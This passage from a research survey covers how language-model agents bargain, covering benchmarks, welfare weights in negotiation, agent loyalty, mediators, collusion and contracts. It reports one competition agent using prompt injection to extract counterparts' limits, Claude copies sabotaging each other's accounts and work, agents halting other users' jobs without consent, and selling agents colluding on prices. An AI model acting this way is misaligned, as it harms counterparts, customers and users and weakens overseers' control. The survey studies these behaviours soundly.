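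The core and the Shapley value can also disagree when the core isn't empty. If a second, identical buyer joins the earlier example with the surplus of 60, and the seller has only one good to sell, the core gives the seller all 60, because if the winning buyer gained anything, the other would offer a little more. The Shapley value gives the seller 40 and each buyer 10, including the one who leaves without the good. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) has an example with the same proportions and explains that the core concerns what a party can insist on, while the Shapley value concerns what it contributes on average. An agent that takes all 60 may be bargaining well, but that doesn't mean it contributed all of it.

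Researchers have just begun to test language models in such settings. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) compares majority rule with unanimity in only 18 three-party games. In theory, when a majority can decide how to divide 90, any two parties can take the full amount, so the core is empty and whoever is left out of an agreement can offer one of the others a better deal. Under unanimity, no pair can act without the third party, so every split is stable, but any party can block a deal that would benefit all three.

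*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies which teams form when agents care only about who else is on their own team. In its model, the output lost to coordination grows faster than team size, so a team of all the agents can have the widest range of skills and still produce less per member than a smaller team. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) has self-interested agents negotiate payments based on the Shapley value, but notes that this value is hard to measure directly. Calculating it exactly would require knowing what every possible team could have achieved, which means 1,023 teams for ten agents.

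### How much value do models create?

Two-party tests are much more developed. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks about online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and renting apartments. The agents see pictures and descriptions of a product and negotiate over the price and other terms, such as delivery speed, return policy or lease length. Each agent knows only its own preferences, and they reach a deal only if both propose the same contract within 20 rounds.

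The main score for a valid deal is

0.99^(round − 1) × (20 + 80*Q*), where *Q* = 4 × *r*₁ × *r*₂

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two parties' gains, divided by the largest possible surplus. *Q* is a version of the Nash product that reaches 1 only if the parties achieve the whole surplus and split it evenly. If the parties in the earlier example agreed in the first round, the deal at 85 would score 53, the fast deal at 95 would score 98, and the deal at 125 would score 44.

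| Model | Average score | One buyer and one seller | Larger markets | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 47.3 | 40.6 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 30.9 | 23.2 | 5.7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 8.2% |

The models nearly always reached an agreement, usually within a few rounds. But their deals achieved only 57% to 67% of the possible surplus on average, so even the best model did only about as well as the buyer and seller who forgot fast delivery. The deals also often divided the surplus unevenly. If Gemini's deals had divided the same surplus evenly, its average score would have been roughly 53.

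Efficiency and fairness were largely separate problems. Claude's deals were close to the Pareto frontier 21.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues also counted the deals that were both efficient and reasonably fair, which roughly means that the worse-off party got at least 28% of the possible surplus. By this lenient standard, the two models were nearly equal, at 8.5% and 8.1%, and no model exceeded 8.9%.

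The agents normally write private notes about what the other side wants before they send a message. Without these notes, Qwen's score fell by 3.5 points with one buyer and one seller, and by 5.7 points in larger markets. This result fits the idea that agents miss joint gains because they don't work out each other's preferences, although the evidence comes from only one model.

In a very different test, models created nearly all the available value. Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A buyer who knows the demand for a product and a seller who doesn't must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The quantity determines how much value there is to share, and the payment divides it.

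Liang and Xu compare the results with a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, which adapts Nash equilibrium to games with hidden information. In this equilibrium, players update their beliefs by the rules of probability as offers arrive. The equilibrium gives a theoretical reference for how quickly negotiators should agree and on what.

The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the best possible surplus, before counting losses from delay. However, they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. If surplus shrinks with each round, as the game assumes, they lost 21% to 34% of the best possible total to delay. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, which seems right, because a few extra messages between two programs do little harm in practice.

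The gap between 95% here and about 60% in AgenticPay probably has more to do with what the agents are told than with which models were used. Liang and Xu's prompts include the payoff formulas, so an agent can calculate which quantities create the most value. In AgenticPay, an agent has to find out what the other side wants through conversation.

More capable models created more value in the supply-chain test. The flagship models achieved 98.9% of the surplus and the weakest tier 91.0%, though the flagships took longer to agree. In 19.2% of its negotiations, the weakest tier accepted a contract that lost money for one party, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. Scoring the models only on how often they reached agreement would have missed these losses.

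Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a similar failure. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent paid $900 because that was less than the usual $1,000. Such mistakes matter more now that agents bargain for real people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, for example, agents traded without checking back with their owners.

### A high deal rate can hide a bad bargain

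Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, look at the agent's own side of the bargain. When two language models negotiate, it's hard to tell whether one did well through skill or because the other was weak. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, therefore replaces the counterpart with a program that has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them.

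Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations over a single price, for up to ten rounds, as buyer or seller. In a third of them no price could suit both sides, so the right choice was to walk away. Almost none of the models made a deal in those cases. The table shows how some of them did when a deal was possible, along with a simple rule that moves 30% of the remaining way towards its reservation price with every offer:

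| Agent | Reached a deal | Share of surplus in those deals | Share over all feasible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

The last column is the product of the first two. Doubao had the highest agreement rate of all the models but claimed far less than Claude Opus 4.6. A user who looked only at the agreement rate would have rated both models and the 30% rule equally.

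Doubao's weak bargaining hurts its principal but not the group. In a negotiation over a single price, every deal produces the same total, so average joint efficiency equals the agreement rate. Doubao ranks first of the 13 models on that measure but twelfth on the share it claimed for itself, while GLM-5.1 ranks twelfth on agreement and second on share. Training a model to raise its own share in TERMS-Bench would mostly teach it to claim value.

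The models also used information poorly. In some versions, the tone of the counterpart's messages reveals its stance, which should help an agent. All 13 models claimed less in those versions than in the corresponding ones without such hints, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, although the difference was within the margin of error for four of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much in response to friendly messages and to pressure disrupting their bargaining.

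Agents also gained little from being given exact probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, calculated from its behaviour so far. This information closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible strategy, and it made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. The agents' own guesses about the counterpart didn't improve over ten rounds.

The ranking held up fairly well with prices of real Amazon products, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings across the 11 models tested both ways. Still, bargaining against a program that follows fixed rules may reward tactics that wouldn't work against one that learns.

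### Warmth and dominance

If friendly messages lead agents to concede too much, a friendly agent should do well against other agents. The largest study of this question is *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition run by researchers at MIT. Agents with instructions from 278 participants in more than 40 countries took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, including the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The sale was only over price, while in the rental contract and job offer both sides could gain by trading terms.

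GPT-4.5 rated each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). The researchers treated these as separate traits, since a negotiator can be both warm and firm. They estimated how each was related to the results while holding the other constant.

Across all negotiations, warmer agents claimed more for themselves, created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents claimed more in the sale of the chair. But among completed deals, warmer agents earned fewer points in the two contract scenarios, and warmth no longer had a significant effect on the value created. Dominant agents got better terms in these deals.

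Warm agents therefore did well mainly because they reached agreement more often. In a hypothetical example, an agent that gains 24 per deal and closes 95% of its negotiations averages 22.8 per negotiation, while one that gains 27 and closes 80% averages 21.6. The first agent also does more for its counterparts, since a failed negotiation gives both sides nothing. But nothing here suggests that warm agents were better at finding trades like the one involving fast delivery.

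Two agents did well with different strategies. One used prompt injection, slipping instructions into its messages to trick its counterparts into revealing the offers they were prepared to make. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. The other analysed both sides' priorities before negotiating and kept this analysis hidden. It earned the most points in the contract scenarios, ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and had the second-highest satisfaction rating.

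The results are correlations, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. Other AI agents gave the satisfaction ratings, though their ratings correlated moderately with human ratings (0.58). The competition also tested only single encounters. If an agent met the same counterparts again, a reputation for injection attacks might make it lose later deals.

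### Do models that win more for themselves also create more in total?

Agents that create more joint value sometimes also gain more for themselves. The agent that prepared carefully in the MIT competition did both, and in AgenticPay the model with the best overall score also had the highest average gains as buyer and as seller. But the AgenticPay result can't settle whether the two go together, because each model played both sides, so any value it created for the other side went to a copy of itself.

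Liang and Xu can separate the two abilities because they also paired different models with each other. More capable models created more value, but a model's developer predicted its share of that value better than its capability did. When models played against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's flagship was highly capable but kept only 27% when it sold to models from other developers. Within OpenAI's family, however, the stronger model got slightly more. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a GPT-5 Mini buyer got 35.2%.

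Each agent's prompt specified how patient it should be, meaning how much it should value a later deal. This setting accounted for 90% of the variation in the agents' shares of the surplus in the experiment. An agent's share therefore reflects its instructions as well as its skill, so comparing two models requires keeping the instructions the same.

An agent can also improve its partner's result more than its own. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) includes a test called the Bargaining Table, in which two players sit at a board with disks of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to themselves or the other player. If they agree about a disk, its assigned owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Every set of matching assignments is a Nash equilibrium with the same total payoff, so the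 players can raise their combined payoff only by avoiding disputes.

Aharon and colleagues had two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss play against the recorded choices of university students:

| Model and instruction | Model's average payoff | Human partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B, standard prompt | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B, told to be greedy | 25.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B, told to cooperate | 29.9 | 18.1 |
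| GPT-oss-120B, standard prompt | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B, told to be greedy | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B, told to cooperate | 29.1 | 32.9 |

With the standard prompt, the larger model earned no more than the smaller one, but its human partners earned 13 points more. A test that scored only the model would have missed this improvement. The greedy instruction lowered both players' payoffs because claiming more disks led to more disputes. More reasoning didn't consistently help either side. The students' choices were fixed in advance, so the study can't show how people would respond to a greedy model over time.

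In other tests, one side's gain from better bargaining is the other's loss. Stanford HAI reports that in retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. If the sale would have happened either way, this 2% goes to the seller and their combined gain stays the same.

Results also conflict on whether better models bargain better. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with people and found that the models tended to stick to prices at the extremes of the possible range, whoever had the stronger position, and that better models were no better at negotiating. Liang and Xu's newer results suggest that better models do bargain better, at least at creating value and avoiding contracts that lose money. *PieArena* (2026), which draws on 167 negotiations between people at a business school and a much larger number involving models,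 reports that the best models now negotiate at the level of MBA students.

Equal results can also come from different behaviour. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that groups of people and groups of language models achieved about the same total surplus in a multiplayer trading game. The models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people proposed trades they considered fair and had more of them rejected. Statistical agents that made aggressive offers did best of all, although the other players often rejected those offers. Frequent rejections therefore do not indicate poor bargaining if there is time to make another offer.

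Yale University announced a further comparison in December 2026, based on 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), it examines which model comes out ahead and why, but the announcement didn't name the models or the winner. Knowing the winner also isn't enough to judge how well a model bargains, since a model can come out ahead by finding a better deal for both sides or by taking a larger share of a worse one.

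## Whose welfare should an AI negotiator serve?

An agent that bargains for one person can also give weight to the other person's welfare, which may leave the person it represents worse off. In the earlier example, the buyer and seller gain 60 between them if they trade with fast delivery, and the price determines how they split this surplus. Now each principal sends an agent. The seller's agent counts only the seller's gain, while the buyer's agent counts the buyer's gain and also gives the seller's gain a welfare weight of *w*.

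### What one-sided concern costs

If the seller gains *x* from a surplus of *S*, the buyer gains *S* − *x*. The buyer's agent adds *w* times the seller's gain, so it values the deal at *S* − (1 − *w*)*x*. Both agents get nothing without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution therefore maximises

*x* × [*S* − (1 − *w*)*x*]

This product is highest when the seller gains *S* ÷ (2(1 − *w*)), which leaves the buyer with

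*S*(1 − 2*w*) ÷ (2(1 − *w*))

The buyer gets half the surplus at *w* = 0, a third at *w* = 1/4 and nothing at *w* = 1/2. With a surplus of 60, the deals look like this:

| Weight of the buyer's agent | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Value to the buyer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1/4 | 110 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 1/2 | 130 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 145 | −15 | 75 | 30 |

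The buyer's agent gets a value of 30 in every row. It counts part of the seller's gain as its own, so it settles for less on the buyer's behalf. It also has more to lose than a selfish agent if the talks fail, because the seller's gain would disappear too. The two gains always add up to 60, so the agent's concern for the seller moves money from buyer to seller without adding any. At weights above 1/2, the agent accepts prices that leave the buyer worse off than no deal.

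If both agents have the same weight and it is below 1, the price returns to 100, because both are equally ready to concede. (At a weight of 1, neither cares what the price is.) But whatever agent the seller sends, the buyer gets a better price by sending one with a lower weight, and the weight can go below zero. A spiteful agent with a weight of −1/2 would get the buyer 40 of the 60 from a selfish counterpart. This makes choosing an agent a social dilemma too. If both principals send agents with a weight of −1, each agent counts the other side's gain as an equal loss, so they can't find a deal that both prefer to walking away.

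Even a buyer who cares about the seller has a reason to send a selfish agent. If the buyer gives the seller's gain a weight of 1/4, a deal at a price of 100 is worth 30 + 7.5 = 37.5 to the buyer, while a deal at 110 is worth only 20 + 10 = 30.

The calculation assumes that the agents know each other's weights. A real counterpart would have to find out how considerate an agent is, perhaps by making low offers and seeing how it responds. The prompt injection in the MIT competition makes such probing plausible.

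### How loyal should an agent be?

The simplest position is strict loyalty, under which an agent pursues only its principal's interest. Most current assistants lean this way. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mostly build them to satisfy one dominant user.

The law of agency also starts from loyalty. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, agents must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their role. But the law doesn't let agents defraud other people for a principal. The American Bar Association's model rules, for example, forbid lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to the other side. The commentary on those rules makes an allowance for bargaining by not ordinarily treating a claim about the lowest settlement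 a client would accept as a statement of material fact.

Anthropic takes a middle position in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. It wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, deals mainly with whose instructions count. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and messages from anyone else have no authority by default. This ranking doesn't specify how much an agent should care about those other people, whom OpenAI protects through separate limits on causing harm.

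Honesty and consideration can limit how an agent bargains without giving it a positive welfare weight. An agent with a weight of 0 can refuse to lie and still get the buyer half the surplus. Its honesty costs the principal money only when a lie would have paid, for instance when a seller's agent must answer a question about a hidden defect.

Consideration is harder to define. Suppose an elderly man offers a painting for $50, and the buyer's agent recognises that it is worth $5,000. A strictly loyal agent pays the $50. An agent that cares equally about everyone might do the same unless it thinks the seller needs the money more, since a higher price would only move money from the buyer to the seller. It is unclear what an agent should do if it is meant to be considerate to the seller without representing him.

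The third position is that an agent should consider the welfare of everyone affected. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) calls for research into training agents to take account of the welfare of other agents and their users. The case for this is strongest when people outside the negotiation could be hurt, because nobody in it represents them. It is weaker for the counterpart, who has an agent too. An agent that gives the counterpart's welfare a weight of 1, equal to its principal's, has no reason to resist any price, so a selfish counterpart could take everything. The agent would also need someone's authorisation to give away its principal's money.

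Strict loyalty can also fail the principal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first, and they soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Over 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in.

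Every agent in this test was following its instructions, but it's hard to imagine three colleagues wanting their assistants to fight like this. A loyal agent has to work out what its principal would want, and that usually includes staying on decent terms with other people. Asking a person to intervene seems right, since only the principals can decide which language to use.

### When agents traded for real people

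Project Deal is the closest thing to a field test of these questions. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then traded with each other on the company's messaging platform. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

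Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated for everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more on average and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus negotiated for the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

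The price differences only move money between the two sides, like the seller's extra gain in the table above. The additional deals may have left both sides better off, but some may have replaced deals that other agents would have made.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of deals made by Opus at 4.05 and those made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. If people can't tell that their agent bargains badly, they probably can't tell that it is giving too much weight to the other side either, which is a practical problem for every position on loyalty.

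Some participants wanted a friendly agent. One, called Mark in the report, didn't want colleagues to think of him as a haggler and hoped to help them take up hobbies. Brian, in contrast, wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interviews.

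Instructions can still matter, since they made a clear difference in Cooperate to Compete and in Liang and Xu's experiment. In Project Deal, the instructions came from volunteers who were trading cheap goods with their colleagues, so even the aggressive instructions may not have been very aggressive.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agents predicted their preferences. An agent's ranking put a pair of books in the same order as its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners, not because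 they traded badly.

Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Someone choosing an agent may therefore want to consider first how well it bargains and what information it has about them, since an agent that serves only its owner will still buy the wrong book if it misjudges their taste. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

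### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A principal can also keep more control by using an AI system only for advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of assistance in an experiment with 243 people. Groups of three traded coloured chips that had a different private value for each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, and the other two privately accepted or declined it. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade.

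Every participant played three games, each with a different kind of help available:

- **Adviser:** the system suggests a move, and the player decides.
- **Coach:** the player drafts a move, and the system comments on it.
- **Delegate:** the system makes the move itself.

The same AI system, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, provided all three kinds of help, and players could ignore it on any turn. They liked the adviser best (44%) and the delegate much less (19%). Yet only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total surplus.

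In all three versions, the system's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own. But players with an adviser or a coach changed, overrode or ignored its suggestions, and ended up trading much as they did without help. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to caution and social norms. The delegate did better because nobody filtered its proposals, not because it was more skilled.

The delegate also helped people who weren't using it, raising the surplus of unassisted counterparts by 21.6%. In the derivation above, the surplus is fixed, so a tougher agent can only take money from the other side. In this game, someone first has to find trades that suit both players, and an agent that finds more of these trades can benefit its counterparts even if it gives their welfare no weight.

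This is the best evidence here that serving one person well can also serve the group, but it comes from a single simplified game with limited communication. The researchers randomly assigned which form of help was available, but people chose whether to use it, so the results are better evidence about offering a delegate than about using one. The evidence that individual users gained was only suggestive.

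### One agent each, or one for everybody?

A group can avoid conflicts of loyalty between agents by sharing one agent. Paliskara and colleagues tested this with up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, three of which they will release as a benchmark called MAMUBench. In each scenario, several people make requests that can't all succeed. Either one agent, the coordinator, receives every request, or each person has their own agent and the agents can message each other.

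The table gives results for the two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

| Setting | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers submit changes before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Urgent patients need a place in a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

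In the fourth setting, a group places an order or makes a booking, and one user has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

Much of the trouble behind these gaps had little to do with whom the agents served. When the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see the message only 47% to 67% of the time. Messages made little difference in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes about the patients. Opus 5 teams there did 11.5 points better when they couldn't message each other.

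Most of the successful remedies left each user with a separate agent:

- **Computing budget:** a lead agent told to rank jobs by value took the Claude teams of four and eight past the coordinator, but not the largest teams.
- **Programmers:** once Opus 5's agents knew the release manager's priorities, the teams reached about 97% of the best outcome, with or without a lead.
- **Clinic:** instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, use facts from other callers and book before the call ended raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5. That beat the coordinator's 84.3%, though a coordinator with the same instructions might do better still.
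- **Group orders:** the researchers reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

So people may not have to give up their own agents to get good results as a group. But the remedies are specific to each setting, and a shared workspace may not have a lead agent or an agreed list of priorities.

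The computing budget also shows why total payoff is an incomplete guide to whom an agent should serve. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had agreed, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that cares about total payoff might approve of the interference, but a user whose overnight job was stopped probably wouldn't.

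### A go-between that both sides trust

Two loyal agents can miss a good deal, such as the earlier one with fast delivery, because neither will reveal what its principal wants. A third party that both sides trust could collect this information without passing it on.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested such a go-between with 344 people, who negotiated the sale of a web address in pairs. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the address by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Some pairs kept whatever deal they reached. For the other pairs, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately after the deal and then proposed a replacement, which took effect only if both sides accepted it.

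A buyer with a product launch coming up will hide the deadline while negotiating the price, since the seller could hold out for more. After they agree on a deal, the buyer can reveal the deadline at little risk, because the seller can't change the price without the buyer's consent. Similarly, in a study of procurement auctions that Yang and Nyarko cite, suppliers recommended the buyer's favorite location 94% of the time after winning, but only 42% when asked beforehand.

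Pairs adopted the model's proposal 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price but added other terms that people's own deals almost never contained. People who had the model as a go-between were more satisfied with the final deal, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, and thought it fairer.

Earlier software for improving signed deals had much less success. In the largest study, 163 pairs had reached an inefficient deal, but only 21 improved it. Those systems relied on preferences people entered before negotiating, and the pairs had to reopen talks to get the improvement. The language model collected people's preferences after the deal and wrote the new proposal itself.

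Yang and Nyarko conclude that the model could routinely find deals that left at least one side better off and neither worse off. People's acceptance of the deals is good evidence for this but not proof, because they may accept a reasonable-looking proposal without working out what it is worth to them. The interview, which the comparison group didn't have, may also explain some of the higher satisfaction.

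Consent doesn't determine how to divide the extra value either. Suppose the buyer and seller had agreed on standard delivery at 85, and a go-between then proposes adding fast delivery. At a price of 105, each gains another 10, but at 96, the buyer gains another 19 and the seller only 1. A go-between that makes only one proposal therefore largely decides how much each side gains.

A go-between also needs a different kind of loyalty from an ordinary agent. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding people's personal data should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer, as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that a company can't be loyal to its users and its shareholders at once, and that the label might help it avoid stricter regulation. Andrew Tuch answered that the law often deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that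 Khan and Pozen confuse a firm's duties with those of its managers. Yang and Nyarko think the objection about divided loyalty is weaker for a go-between that serves two people in one transaction and doesn't make money from their information. The objection would regain much of its strength if the go-between belonged to a marketplace that earns a commission from one side.

### When cooperation is collusion

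Agents that cooperate well with each other may harm others by doing so. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market. Each paid the same wholesale price and had the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

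The agents here were copies of similar models, and Anthropic suspects that agents that think alike may easily stop competing. These agents were selfish, so this doesn't require concern for others, but concern for the wrong group could make the problem worse. Cassel and colleagues warn that concern for other models' welfare could make misaligned agents more likely to work together.

A score that includes only the players' payoffs can't detect this. Imagine two sellers who each pay 10 for a product, and customers who buy 20 − *p* units at a price of *p*. If competition keeps the price at 10, the sellers make no profit, and the customers gain 50 beyond what they pay. The sellers could agree to charge 15, or they could share a delivery van that saves them 25:

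| Change compared with competing | Sellers | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a price of 15 | +25 | −37.5 | −12.5 |
| Share a delivery van | +25 | 0 | +25 |

In a two-player test, both would count as equally good cooperation. Researchers could give a model both situations, keeping the players' payoffs identical and varying only the harm to customers. A model that cares about everyone affected should share the van but refuse to fix the price. If it agrees to both, it is responding only to the players' payoffs. Researchers could also estimate how much weight the model gives to people outside the deal by gradually increasing the customers' loss.

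Reading the agents' messages would help, because agents that will propose a deal only in private probably expect somebody to object. But it wouldn't be enough, since Anthropic's agents matched prices without sending any messages. Searching for threats wouldn't be enough either. *More on algorithmic culture*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes pricing strategies that contain no explicit threats, form a Nash equilibrium and still lead to nearly monopoly prices. Researchers therefore also need to compare the agents' prices with those that competition would produce.

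But harm to outsiders doesn't prove collusion. If the shared van lets the two sellers deliver faster, a third seller may lose customers through ordinary competition. Including everyone's payoffs helps distinguish collusion from competition, but someone still has to decide which losses outsiders should have to accept.

Collusion against overseers needs a different kind of test, because it takes away their ability to notice and correct mistakes, which a payoff table rarely includes. Researchers could let one agent discover that another has broken a rule, and vary how much the rule-breaker would suffer if reported. They would have to test the agents together as well as individually. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group doesn't necessarily share the safety properties of its members, and may have dangerous capabilities that none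 of them has alone.

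## Can rules, contracts or training bring self-interest and group welfare together?

When selfish players end up with an outcome they all dislike, somebody can change the game so that cooperating is in each player's interest, for example by fining players who defect. Another option is to change the players so that they care about more than their own payoffs, for example by instructing them to be considerate.

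### Four ways to change the game

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, to compare ways of changing the game. They used four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the three-player public goods game and the trust game described earlier. In the fourth, the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. If both choose $5, each earns $5, but a seller who drops to $4 earns $6. A seller gains by undercutting at any shared price above $2, but if both drop to $2, each earns only $2.

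The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. All of them except GPT-4o almost always defected in the unmodified games.

The researchers then added one of four cooperation mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three.
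- **Reputation:** players get new partners every round and see how each partner behaved recently. An extended version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.
- **Mediation:** a player may hand its decision to a mediator, whose published plan can depend on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

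For mediation and contracts, each model drafted a proposal and the models voted on which one to use. A contract took effect only if all the players then accepted it.

### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the two players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator an amount *t*. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
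| **Row defects** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The smallest payment that makes cooperating a best reply in both cases is therefore 1 point, which leaves Row indifferent. With any larger payment, cooperating is strictly better whatever Column does. Defecting lowers the other player's score by 2 points, but the payment only has to cancel the 1 point that the defector gains. When both cooperate, neither pays.

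Under this contract, a selfish player acts like a player with no contract who values the other's payoff more than half as much as its own. Other versions of the dilemma have two thresholds for the payment, as they do for welfare weights. The payment must be at least *T* − *R* to make cooperating a best reply to a cooperator, and at least *P* − *S* to make it a best reply to a defector. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, these amounts are 1 and 3, so a payment of 2 would make mutual cooperation stable but leave mutual defection stable too.

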